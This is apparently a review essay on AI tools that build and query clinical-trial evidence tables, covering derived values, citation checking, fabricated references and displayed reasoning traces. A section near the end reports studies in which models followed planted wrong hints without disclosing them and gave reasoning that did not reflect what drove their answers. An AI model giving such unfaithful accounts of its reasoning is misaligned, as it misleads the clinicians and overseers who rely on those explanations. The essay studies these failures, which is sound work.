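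Reusing a program adds another risk, because the sampled rows come only from the first question. A program that returns PD-1 for pembrolizumab, CTLA-4 for ipilimumab and PD-L1 for everything else would be right about all four small cell lung trials. But if FD-SCoPE later reused it for a trial of tremelimumab, which blocks CTLA-4, it would wrongly return PD-L1. The dictionary version above is safer because an unknown drug causes an error, which sends the question back to the model.

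A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that the same model writes the program and produces the values used to test it. The test therefore measures only whether the program reproduces the model's judgment. If the model misclassifies durvalumab as a PD-1 blocker, it will probably write that error into the program and repeat it when it reads the row, so the two labels will match even though both are wrong.

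When Roy Choudhury and colleagues turned programs off, F1 on the 304 questions fell from 78.0% to 77.9%. Answers to two questions improved and answers to two others got worse. The programs seem to reproduce the answers the model would have given without them, including its mistakes.

Such programs are still useful because they apply the same rule to every row and every later question, whereas people deriving the attribute by hand may not. A pharmacologist can also read the rule in the program. But calling a program "verified" is an overstatement if it has only matched the answers of the model that wrote it. Verification requires an outside source, such as a drug reference or values that an expert has corrected.

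### How accurate the derived values are

Across the 1,500 questions, FD-SCoPE had an F1 of 77.7% for derived values, compared with 64.8% to 73.4% for the four alternatives. It got every row right for 67.0% of questions, so about one answer in three had at least one missing, extra or mislabeled trial. The BlendSQL-style system was next best, at 59.1%.

These scores combine finding the trials with deriving the values. Comparing them with the F1 for finding the trials gives a rough idea of how much each system loses in the second step:

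| System | F1, finding trials | F1, derived values | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-SCoPE | 88.1% | 77.7% | 10.4 |
| BlendSQL style | 84.8% | 73.4% | 11.4 |
| Code agent | 81.7% | 67.9% | 13.8 |
| Row retrieval | 75.7% | 66.1% | 9.6 |
| Whole-table prompting | 77.6% | 64.8% | 12.8 |

The drops are fairly similar, and the smallest is for row retrieval, in which the model just reads the rows. FD-SCoPE's method of deriving values is therefore about as accurate as the others, and most of its lead comes from selecting trials better.

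The scoring also treats equivalent labels, such as "PD1" and "PD-1", as the same. Without this allowance, FD-SCoPE's F1 falls to 62.1%. The difference would not matter to someone reading the answer, but anyone merging it into an existing spreadsheet would have to make the labels consistent.

Averages hide very large differences between attributes. Roy Choudhury and colleagues broke down the scores for 1,201 of the questions, before FD-SCoPE had learned from any corrections:

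| Attribute | FD-SCoPE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MEK inhibitor | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Phase group | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| Brand name | 89.3% | 87.4% |
| Drug target class | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| Primary endpoint type | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Platinum agent | 56.0% | 53.7% |
| Dosing schedule | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Chemotherapy backbone | 13.9% | 10.8% |
| Endpoint role | 0.0% | 40.2% |

The 87.9% score for target class is close to the average score for finding the trials, which suggests that most of the remaining errors are extra trials rather than wrong classes. FD-SCoPE did much worse with free text about regimens and endpoints. The model probably wrote dosing schedules differently from the answer key rather than misreading them, because F1 for this attribute rose to 93.1% once the system had seen corrected examples. Many of these errors may therefore be mismatched conventions rather than hallucinated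 facts, but a reviewer still cannot use the output without knowing which convention it follows.

FD-SCoPE scored zero on endpoint role for a different reason. These questions do not specify which endpoint field they refer to, yet the planner must name one of the visible columns as its source. Three of the four alternatives also scored zero, while the fourth, row retrieval, reached 40.2%, perhaps because it reads whole rows without first choosing a field. A better plan format would let the planner mark the source as unclear.

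### Why two baselines improved so much between papers

Both papers compare their systems with BlendSQL and EHRAgent, but the scores are hard to reconcile:

| Method | SCoPE paper, three models | FD-SCoPE paper |
|---|---|---|
| BlendSQL | 5.6–11.6% | 73.4% |
| EHRAgent | 31.0–34.9% | 67.9% |
| Plain prompting with the whole table | 56.3–73.5% | 64.8% |

The two papers use the same questions and table, and their scores probably differ mainly because of implementation. For the second paper, the researchers wrote their own versions of the methods for a single table, following the general workflow of each. The second paper also uses a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, but that cannot explain much of the difference, because plain prompting with the whole table scored within the earlier range. More lenient scoring doesn't explain it either, since the BlendSQL-style system scored 56.6% even without the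 allowance for equivalent labels.

BlendSQL is a version of SQL in which a query can call a language model, for example to label every value in a column. Glenn, Dakle and colleagues (2024) first evaluated it in *BlendSQL*, using questions that combine Wikipedia tables with text. It scored 52.9%, compared with 49.1% for plain prompting, even though it produced no prediction for a third of the questions.

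*Weaver* (Khoja, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with SCoPE, reported worse results for BlendSQL, which scored 26.0% on another set of table questions while plain prompting scored 60.4%. Only 66% of the BlendSQL queries ran, and the method often failed when the model's output had the wrong data type. A query can also miss a match if the model returns "Washington D.C." when the database has "Washington DC". *Play by the Type Rules* (Glenn, Samuel and Liu, 2025) gained up to 6.6 points by forcing the model's output into a type or value that the database accepts.

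EHRAgent was also run in a very different setting from its original one. *EHRAgent* (2024) describes a system that writes code to answer questions over databases of patient records, and evaluates it with GPT-4. Running it with smaller models on a single table of trials tests how well the method transfers as much as how good it is.

The SCoPE paper's gaps of 30 to 70 points over these two methods are therefore a poor measure of the value of planning. Its comparison with ordinary prompting, where the gain ranged from zero to seven points, is more informative. Similarly, the best estimate of FD-SCoPE's advantage over a competent alternative is its 4.2-point lead over the BlendSQL-style system. This may overstate the advantage, since FD-SCoPE's developers had access to the benchmark. The BlendSQL-style system also used less than half as many tokens as FD-SCoPE.

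### Whether the evidence is really in the row

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues aim for every answer to be inferable from the table, and some attributes meet that aim. If a regimen is recorded as "Pembrolizumab+Pemetrexed", a reader can see that pemetrexed is the added drug. Target class cannot be inferred from the table, because the row does not state that the drug nivolumab targets PD-1.

The prompts for the one-step methods are inconsistent on this point. They include an instruction not to use outside knowledge, followed by an example that converts atezolizumab to PD-L1. A model that followed the instruction strictly could copy the classes of the drugs in the examples but would have to leave the class blank for nivolumab. That blank would count as an error, so the benchmark rewards the model for using knowledge that its instructions forbid.

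Roy Choudhury and colleagues define derivation more accurately, as applying a clinical or analytical rule to recorded information, and use nivolumab and PD-1 as their example. The rule is separate evidence and needs its own source. *Text2SQL is Not Enough* (2024) makes a related distinction between database questions that need knowledge of the world and those that need reasoning about meaning. Deriving target class, brand name or platinum agent requires knowledge of drugs, while grouping trials into bands by size or follow-up requires a convention for setting the boundaries.

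*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all but one of the models tested did well on multiple-choice questions linking drugs to their classes. For 13 well-known cancer drugs, relying on a model's knowledge of drugs will usually give the right answer, but a user cannot tell a remembered fact from a guess.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, studied one source of such guesses, the endings that indicate class in many drug names, such as "-cillin" for certain antibiotics. The researchers attached real endings to invented beginnings to make names such as "dimicillin", and found that models often described these nonexistent drugs as real medicines. They then took 653 real drugs and replaced the beginning, the ending or both with nonsense to find out which part the model relied on. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, relied mainly on the ending alone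 for 206 drugs and on the full name for 157. It chose the right definition about 93% of the time in both groups, so accuracy did not show which answers came from knowledge of the specific drug. The models also rarely mentioned that they were relying on the ending.

Inferring a drug's target from the ending of its name is unreliable for checkpoint inhibitors. Atezolizumab and pembrolizumab both end in "-lizumab", but the first blocks PD-L1 and the second blocks PD-1. MEK inhibitors are easier to identify because their names usually end in "-metinib", and Mo and colleagues list them among the classes with the most informative endings. This may partly explain FD-SCoPE's perfect score on MEK inhibitors.

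A living evidence table is likely to expose the problem because it keeps receiving trials of new drugs. A model may never have seen a drug that was approved after its training, but it can still produce a plausible class from the name. The current benchmark cannot measure this risk, since its trials stop in 2021 and its drugs are well known. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how much memorization contributes to the scores. A simple test would be to replace the drug names with invented ones and check whether the tool leaves the class blank, as it would if it relied on visible evidence.

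The safest option is to use a recorded value when one exists instead of deriving it. For example, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' test of FD-NL2SQL includes questions that filter directly on the class column that the SCoPE benchmark hides. If a table has no such column, its curators could add a short reference list with each drug's class and a citation for it. An expert could check the whole list of 13 drugs in a few minutes. The tool would then look up the class, and a user could check the drug's name in the trial record and the source for its class.

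## Checking values and claims against the cited source

When an answer matches the trial record, the user knows only that the tool read the table correctly. The values in the table may still be wrong, because people make many mistakes when copying them from publications. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a large audit of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials) that could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials. It also cites a review that found reports of error rates as high as 50%.

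A careful user therefore has to check the publication itself. The same applies to tools that answer in prose from articles or guidelines, without a table.

### Four levels at which a citation can fail

Suppose a tool states that patients in a trial survived for a median of 14 months, and cites the trial's publication.

| Level | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The publication exists | The model invented the reference |
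| Retrieval | The tool had the text when it answered | The model named a real paper from memory |
| Support | The cited passage backs the claim | The passage gives 11 months |
| Fit | The claim is right for the question | The 14 months applies to one subgroup, but the user asked about all patients |

Software can check that a cited source exists by looking up the reference, and that the tool retrieved it by comparing the citation with a log of what the tool fetched. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires reading the passage. Checking whether it fits the question is the hardest to automate because the checker also has to understand the question.

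*A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* (Spencer, 2026) separates errors in a similar way for a tool that summarizes scientific papers. The tool may cite a study that doesn't exist, attribute a finding to the wrong study, or write a summary that reflects the model's training rather than the papers it retrieved. Spencer checked citations against the retrieved papers and found that people still needed to check the output.

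### How EviSearch fills and checks a cell

EviSearch, another system from Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic, turns a trial publication into a row of an evidence table. Ahuja and colleagues tested it on a 133-column table on metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer, which has spread but still responds to hormone-lowering treatment. Each column has a written definition that specifies the statistic, patient group, treatment arm, time point and unit.

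Three agents, which are language models with tools and a task, each fill in every column. The first gets the whole document, including an image of each page. The second starts with no pages and searches for relevant ones. It gets these only as text, so it misses values that appear only in figures. The third, the reconciliation agent, extracts the values itself before it can see the other two agents' answers. It then compares all three sets of answers and chooses a final value.

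A separate component, the attribution verifier, checks candidate values in four steps:

1. It receives the candidate value and the pages that the agent cited for it.
2. It reads the text and images of those pages and works out its own answer for the column.
3. It compares its answer with the candidate.
4. It returns the page, a supporting quotation, the type of evidence (text, table or figure) and whether the two answers match.

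The order of the second and third steps matters. A verifier that only looked for "14 months" would find it on the page even if it was the result for the wrong treatment arm. Working out the answer first lets the verifier partly check whether the number belongs in that column, as well as whether it appears in the source.

The safeguard could be stronger, because the verifier has the candidate value from the start and is only instructed to reach its own answer first. For the reconciliation agent, the software withholds the other answers until the agent has finished its own extraction. Withholding the candidate value from the verifier in the same way would be a stricter test and seems easy.

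EviSearch's verifier runs on the same model as its agents, Qwen3.6-27B, so it may repeat their misreadings. FD-SCoPE has a similar problem when a model tests its own programs. EviSearch's check is still better because the verifier must go back to the publication and return a quotation that a person can read.

### Cited, reproduced and correct

Ahuja and colleagues compared EviSearch with two of its agents working alone and with a simpler method that extracts the values in a single pass:

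| System | Values with a citation | Values a second reading reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0% | Not tested | 89.01% |
| Whole-document agent | 99.7% | Not tested | 89.71% |
| Search agent | 100.0% | Not tested | 92.27% |
| EviSearch | 100.0% | 98.9% | 91.70% |

EviSearch's 100% citation rate is close to automatic, since the system does not accept a value without a citation. The search agent, which had no verifier, also cited a page for every value. A high citation rate therefore means that users have a source to check, but it doesn't show that the values are right.

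The 98.9% covers only the values that EviSearch stated, while the 91.7% accuracy figure covers every cell, including those EviSearch wrongly left empty, and counts partly correct answers as half. The gap of about 7 percentage points is therefore not the share of values that are reproducible but wrong.

Ahuja and colleagues also estimate what accuracy would be if a reviewer corrected the errors in certain groups of cells. These estimates give a rough idea of where the 8.3 missing points are:

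| Cells | Share of all cells | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| The two extraction agents disagreed, or the verifier did not reproduce the value | 15.6% | 3.5 points |
| Both agents left the cell empty | 47.8% | 2.8 points |
| Both agents agreed on a value and the verifier reproduced it | 36.6% | 2.0 points |

When two agents agree and a verifier confirms their value, the loss is still about 5% of the available score, or roughly one wrong value in twenty. Some of these may be scoring errors, because another language model, Claude Opus 5, graded the values against clinicians' annotations, and 0.8% of the annotations contradict the page they cite.

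Citations do little to help reviewers catch omissions. EviSearch requires the agent to explain why it left a cell blank, including which pages it read, but a blank cell has no quotation for a reviewer to check.

EviSearch's verifier did not make the table more accurate, and the search agent alone scored slightly higher than the full system. Ahuja and colleagues say the system's advantage is that it traces values to their source and identifies doubtful ones. The tracing is incomplete for numbers, though. When a user clicks on a numeric value, the highlighted region contains all of its numbers in 73% of cases and some of them in another 9%. The remaining numbers are not printed on the cited page, for example because an agent calculated them or read them from a figure, so the user has to work them out again.

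### Why rejecting unconfirmed values failed

Ahuja and colleagues tested a strict rule that discards any value the verifier cannot reproduce. The rule removed values from 2.1% of all cells, and 53% of the removed values were correct. The verifier's objections corrected 0.26% of cells and made 0.34% wrong, so the rule made the table slightly less accurate.

When the verifier can't find a value in the cited source, it can't tell whether the source lacks the value or the verifier missed it. Models are poor at noticing missing trials because they have the same difficulty recognizing absence. Removing every value the verifier can't find also replaces questionable values, which a reviewer could check, with blanks that nobody has a reason to look at.

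The final version of EviSearch keeps a value that the verifier cannot reproduce, marks it as uncorroborated and sends it to a human reviewer. The verifier's objections now lead to corrections in 0.38% of cells and new errors in 0.34%, a negligible gain, so they are mainly useful as warnings. If a tool later answers questions from the table, it should show the warning next to the value so that the reader sees it.

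### References from memory and from retrieval

Tools that answer in prose have a more basic problem if they write references from memory. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. They turned off web search and told the models not to make anything up. Two experts looked up all 300 references. They found errors in 55.0%, including minor ones such as a wrong page number, and 28.3% did not exist.

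DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Fabricated references were more likely than others to lack an identifier, such as a DOI, but a missing identifier is not a reliable warning sign. All eight of DeepSeek-V3's fabricated references had an identifier, and three of the 85 fabricated references overall had one that led to a real publication.

Retrieval largely solves the problem of fabricated citations. The tool searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, works this way, and its chief executive says it provides sources for every query, according to Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations it gave in response to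 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not assess whether the references supported the answers, so the result concerns only whether the references exist.

### What retrieval did in the guideline benchmark

Retrieval can also improve the answers themselves. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions based on a German guideline for cancer of the mouth. Five models answered them, once without help and once with five passages retrieved from the guideline. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the guideline's answer. It had no information about which model had written the answer or whether that model had used retrieval. It flagged hallucinations in these shares of answers:

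| Model | Without the guideline | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |
| All five | 42% | 4% |

Each model was compared with itself, so differences between models cannot explain the drop. On 25 new questions, the rate fell from 32% to 1%.

Accuracy improved less, by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The gains for the two strongest models, DeepSeek and GPT-5, were not statistically significant. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 out of 5 with no hallucinations, so some of the remaining errors came from retrieving the wrong passages.

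The hallucination rates depend heavily on who rates the answers. Three surgeons also rated them, but their ratings were not blind, because they could tell with 98.5% accuracy which answers had used the guideline. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, compared with the judge's 36%, and flagged more (7.3%) in answers from a GPT-5 tool that had the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues rely on the judge's figures rather than the surgeons'. The large drop in all five models makes a real benefit likely, but 42% and 4% are not precise estimates.

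The test also favors retrieval, because the correct answers came from the same document that the tool searched. A tool that searches the medical literature has to find the right source among many that disagree. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* points out that the usual search methods look for text that resembles the question, which is not necessarily the best evidence.

### Whether the passage supports the claim

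A model can give the right answer without a source that supports it. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested this on risk of bias, the likelihood that a trial's design or conduct distorted its results. Reviewers judge it with a standard Cochrane questionnaire. The researchers gave 97 trial reports to GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, which filled in the questionnaire and explained each answer.

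For each answer, a search program then picked the five passages of the report that best matched the question, the answer and the explanation. GPT-5 judged whether these passages supported the answer, contradicted it, or did neither, and had to support its verdict with a quotation.

The models agreed with the human reviewers 90% to 98% of the time when the researchers grouped the ratings into two broad categories, but exact agreement was only 42% to 71%. The passages supported only 60% to 65% of the answers from GPT-5, the best of the three models. A tool could therefore pass a test of agreement with experts and still leave a reader unable to confirm about a third of its answers.

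Some of those answers may not be hallucinations. The judge saw at most 7,000 characters of a report, in passages of 1,400 characters, so it may have missed support elsewhere. Some correct answers also have no passage to quote. For example, "no information" is the right answer if a report never mentions how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. GPT-5 also judged its own answers along with those of the other two models, which could have favored it.

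Answers are easier to check when they link to single sentences in the source. *CLINICALTRIALSHUB* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that combines ClinicalTrials.gov with articles from PubMed. Users can ask questions about a trial and click a citation to see the source sentence highlighted in the text.

To choose a model for this feature, Park and colleagues tested candidates on 100 medical questions from a general test of grounding. An answer passed only if the source supported every sentence that needed support. Three models judged the answers, and the average scores were 0.897 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.767 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.680 for GPT-5.1. Even the best model had at least one unsupported sentence in roughly one answer in ten. The researchers had selected the questions with the shortest answers, and longer answers would probably do worse because they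 have more sentences that can fail.

This test did not use ClinicalTrialsHub's own answers or check whether its links led to the right sentences. Seven professionals who tried the system rated its answers 4.86 out of 5, but those ratings measure how good the answers seemed. Finding out how often the links are right would still require checking a sample of answers sentence by sentence.

### Well cited and still wrong

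In *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model Outputs*, Harada (2026) uses "citation veneer" to describe answers that look well sourced but are wrong or poorly supported. Harada's audit focuses on one kind, where the source supports the answer as written but the answer is still wrong. This can happen when an answer omits a qualification, for example by giving a dose without mentioning the patients who should not receive it.

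In the audit, 25.8% of answers in a "rushed" style had this fault, compared with 3.3% in a style that imitated careful checking. Harada scripted the answers to test the scoring method, without using a live model, so these are not error rates for real tools. Harada also labeled all the answers alone. The audit's useful idea is to score support and correctness separately for each answer. If a tool reports only the average for each, readers can't tell how many answers are supported but wrong.

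Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found errors of this sort in OpenEvidence and published their study in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two examples. OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, and it answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarizing research that did not apply. The school also mentions a dangerously high dose.

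In the miscarriage example, the cited research is real but irrelevant to the question. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice on a blog for Wisconsin's medical librarians, reports that the study also found errors in how the tool summarizes its sources, a type of error that earlier research had largely overlooked. Individual examples can't establish how common these errors are, but they do show that answers can be unreliable even when none of almost 5,000 citations is confirmed to be fabricated.

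A larger comparison in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 raised doubts about whether specialized tools give better answers than general models. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from two standard medical tests and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. For the physician-based questions, three doctors rated each answer without knowing which system had written it.

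The 500 test questions are weak evidence because the general models may have seen the answers in training. Peer reviewers raised this problem, so the researchers added the physicians' questions. These are more convincing evidence, although the sample is small and the researchers did not publish all of them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that the ratings may also favor the general models because those models write more fluently.

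OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann defended the study and said the authors had disclosed the relevant interests. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes the evidence on the tool as heterogeneous.

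The doctors in the *Nature Medicine* comparison rated correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, but not whether the cited sources support the answer. A general model could give better answers on average and still leave a clinician with less to check a particular answer against. That is a serious drawback for evidence review, where someone has to defend each value.

### Errors that grounding passes on

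An answer grounded in a source repeats the source's mistakes. The tests of SCoPE and FD-SCoPE cannot detect such mistakes, because they treat the IOTOX table as correct. If the table lists the wrong control treatment for a trial, a tool that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

Small error rates add up when a question depends on several cells. In EviSearch's output, 91.7% of table cells were right before any human review. If errors are independent, a question that uses three fields will have all three right for only about 77% of trials (0.917³). This estimate is probably too low for simple fields such as a trial's phase. Storing a page and quotation with each cell would let users trace an answer to the row and then to the publication.

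A trial's publication and its registry entry can disagree. Park and colleagues note that results on ClinicalTrials.gov may be missing or out of date because enforcement of the reporting rules is limited. But registry entries often list many secondary outcomes and side effects, while articles concentrate on the main results. An interim article can also differ from the final one. Two tools could therefore give different answers about the same trial, even if both cite their sources accurately. A tool should name the document and version it used, and show both values when it finds a conflict.

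Some sources turn out to be unreliable after publication. In 2026, a journal retracted LungTIME-C01, a randomized phase 3 trial that tested whether the time of day at which lung cancer patients receive immunotherapy affects their survival. Fierce Pharma's *Nature retracts provocative PD-1 study* quotes the retraction note, in which the editors "no longer have confidence in the integrity of the results". A living evidence table could easily have included the trial before then, since a tool could retrieve the publication and EviSearch's verifier could reproduce its numbers from the page. Catching the problem requires separately checking every publication against retraction notices each time the table is updated.

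Finally, a source can be accurate but old, like the copy of IOTOX that stops in 2021. The guideline in Vollmer and colleagues' benchmark dates from March 2021. Because the answer key comes from that guideline, a model could lose points for giving newer advice. At a minimum, each answer should include the date when the curators last searched for new trials. The date of the newest record is not a substitute, because a table with no recent trials may be out of date, or nobody may have published anything new on its topic.

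## Showing the intermediate steps

A citation helps a user check a value, but it doesn't show how the tool interpreted the question, so the designers also show the steps between the question and the answer. The stored record of these steps is called a trace.

### What each tool shows

According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, FD-NL2SQL shows the sub-questions it extracted, the approved examples it retrieved, the SQL it wrote and the rows the query returned. An expert can accept, edit or reject the SQL. The system adds accepted and edited queries to its bank of examples, so a mistake the expert overlooks can affect later answers.

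SCoPE records the selected row numbers, a reason for the selection, and the plan, which also restates the question's filter in words. The last step returns only the values because its prompt forbids explanations.

FD-SCoPE stores a trace for every question. The trace records the question's route (a query alone, or a query followed by derivation), the conditions as matched to the table, the retrieved examples, the SQL, the results and the method used to derive the values.

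### A trace with one condition missing

The small cell lung question has only one condition, so suppose the user adds a publication date: "In small cell lung trials published in 2018 or later, classify the drug by target class." The middle column below shows roughly what an FD-SCoPE trace would look like. In the right-hand column, the tool omits the year condition at the first step.

| Step | Correct trace | Trace without the year |
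|---|---|---|
| Route | Query, then derivation | Query, then derivation |
| Conditions | Cancer type is Small Cell Lung; year is 2018 or later | Cancer type is Small Cell Lung |
| Retrieved examples | Approved queries about lung cancer and about years | Approved queries about lung cancer |
| Filter in the SQL | `"Cancer type" = 'Small Cell Lung' AND "Year" >= 2018` | `"Cancer type" = 'Small Cell Lung'` |
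| Selected trials | IMpower133, CASPIAN, KEYNOTE-604 | IMpower133, CASPIAN, KEYNOTE-604, CA184-156 |
| Derivation method | Stored program that maps drug names to classes | Stored program that maps drug names to classes |
| Answer | PD-L1, PD-L1, PD-1 | PD-L1, PD-L1, PD-1, CTLA-4 |

A user would see only one of these traces. In the faulty one, the query matches the listed condition and runs without an error, and all four labels are correct. To spot the mistake, the user has to reread the question and notice that the trace leaves out one of its conditions.

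The results may help the user notice an error. Unless the user asks for particular fields, FD-SCoPE instructs the model to display each trial's year, so 2016 would appear next to CA184-156. A missing phase condition would be harder to notice, because the model is instructed to display the columns it filters on. If it omits the phase filter, it may also omit the column that would expose the error.

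Some omissions are even harder to notice. If the model writes `"Year" > 2018` instead of `"Year" >= 2018`, the query excludes IMpower133, because its results came out in 2018. The user can see the condition on the screen but has to know what the missing equals sign does to recognize the error.

Users also need to know what the columns mean. The FD-SCoPE paper includes one sample question about trials that "began in 2018 or later" and another about trials published in those years. The table's year column seems to hold the publication year, and most trials start well before their results are published. A query on that column would look right for both questions but answer only the second.

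Traces would be easier to check if the tool showed how many records remain after each condition and listed stored values similar to the one it chose. If a disease appeared in the table under two labels, the user would then see the label missing from the query.

### Steps that ran and steps that a model described

Some steps in a trace are executed steps, which directly produce the answer. In FD-SCoPE, the database runs the displayed query, and that query alone determines which trials the answer covers. Anyone with the same table can rerun it. A stored program that assigns drug classes is also an executed step and can be rerun in the same way.

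Other steps are narrated, meaning that a model described what it was doing or about to do. A plan or stated reason may be accurate, but the answer doesn't have to follow from it.

SCoPE's final step can depart from most of the plan. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues print the prompt for this step, which tells the model to use the planner's source column and rules "when helpful" and to follow its labeling rules "whenever possible". If the plan wrongly states that durvalumab blocks PD-1, the model can ignore it and return PD-L1. The user would then see a correct answer with a wrong explanation. The model can also ignore a correct plan and return a wrong answer. Only the plan's choice of columns is binding, because the final step receives just the columns that the plan lists.

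The reason SCoPE gives for selecting rows is weaker evidence. The required output format puts the row numbers before the reason. Language models write from left to right, so the reason comes too late to influence the selection.

The plan's restatement of the filter can also mislead. The planner receives the question but doesn't choose the rows, so it could write "small cell lung trials from 2018 or later" about a set that includes a trial from 2016.

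FD-SCoPE is stricter and prompts its model to follow the planner's rules "exactly" when deriving values row by row. The instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, but it applies to only a fifth of the derived-attribute questions, since programs handle most of the others.

When FD-SCoPE learns a program from corrections, it also prompts the model for "one sentence a clinician can verify". FD-SCoPE runs the program, and the sentence is only the model's description of it. "Assigns each drug to its target class" would describe both a correct program and one that puts tremelimumab in the wrong class, so a clinician who reads only the sentence could approve either.

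SCoPE's code variant made every step binding and scored 7 to 60 points lower than the normal version. A model that can depart from a bad rule will sometimes still answer correctly, but the displayed rule may not be the one it used.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives an answer

Few studies have tested this in medicine, but some have used medical exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 such questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then blanked out the part of the question behind each step, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

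Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If several clues point to the same diagnosis, removing one may not change the answer even if the model used them all. Similarly, if someone deleted "atezolizumab" from the IMpower133 row of a trial table, a model might still answer PD-L1 because it recognizes the trial. The test would count the drug name as unnecessary, although the model may have relied on it before it was deleted. This could also explain why correct answers scored lower, since easy questions tend to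 have more clues than they need. Bolla and colleagues accept that their test measures how sensitive the output is and does not reveal the model's internal process.

A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They added a hint to each question that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the cases with a wrong hint, while GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. A clinician who writes "atezolizumab is a PD-1 drug, isn't it?" could influence an answer in the same way, and the written reasoning might not mention it.

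An earlier test, *Walk the Talk?* (2025), also used medical exam questions. It rated GPT-3.5's explanations as moderately faithful, meaning they partly matched what influenced its answers. It rated explanations from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as less faithful. Even a correct answer may come with faulty reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used grade-school math problems because a program can check every step. It found invalid reasoning behind 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems.

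However, a model's written reasoning does affect its answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into three models' reasoning to steer them away from an item they normally included in over 99% of responses. The share fell by 73 to 92 percentage points. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), researchers replaced the correct answer in a model's reasoning with a wrong one. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the model still had all the evidence.

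A plan like SCoPE's can affect the final answer, and a wrong plan can override what the row contains. But a user can't tell from the plan how much it affected the answer. The designers could measure this effect by swapping PD-1 and PD-L1 in the plan's rules and counting how many labels change.

### Whether people catch errors when they see the steps

No clinician used FD-SCoPE in its evaluation, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did not run a prospective user study of FD-NL2SQL. The evidence on how people use the intermediate steps a tool shows them comes from other tools.

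Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) ran the closest test, in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. They gave 12 questions about books, geography and American legislators to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote SQL by hand. The other half used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote SQL that they could read and edit before running it.

The tool's users were 31% faster but got only 46% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap narrows to 50% against 64% if one participant, for whom the tool kept timing out, is excluded.

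Of the tool users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible results. For example, one question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, which gave 39 instead of 21, even though they knew SQL and could see the query.

Checking was easier for these participants than it would be for most clinicians, because they could read SQL and each question came with a hint about the right columns. The study doesn't show whether seeing the SQL helped, because nobody used the tool with the SQL hidden.

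Explanations in ordinary language are easier to read, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with science and math problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. They chose people who could follow the explanations but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

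| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
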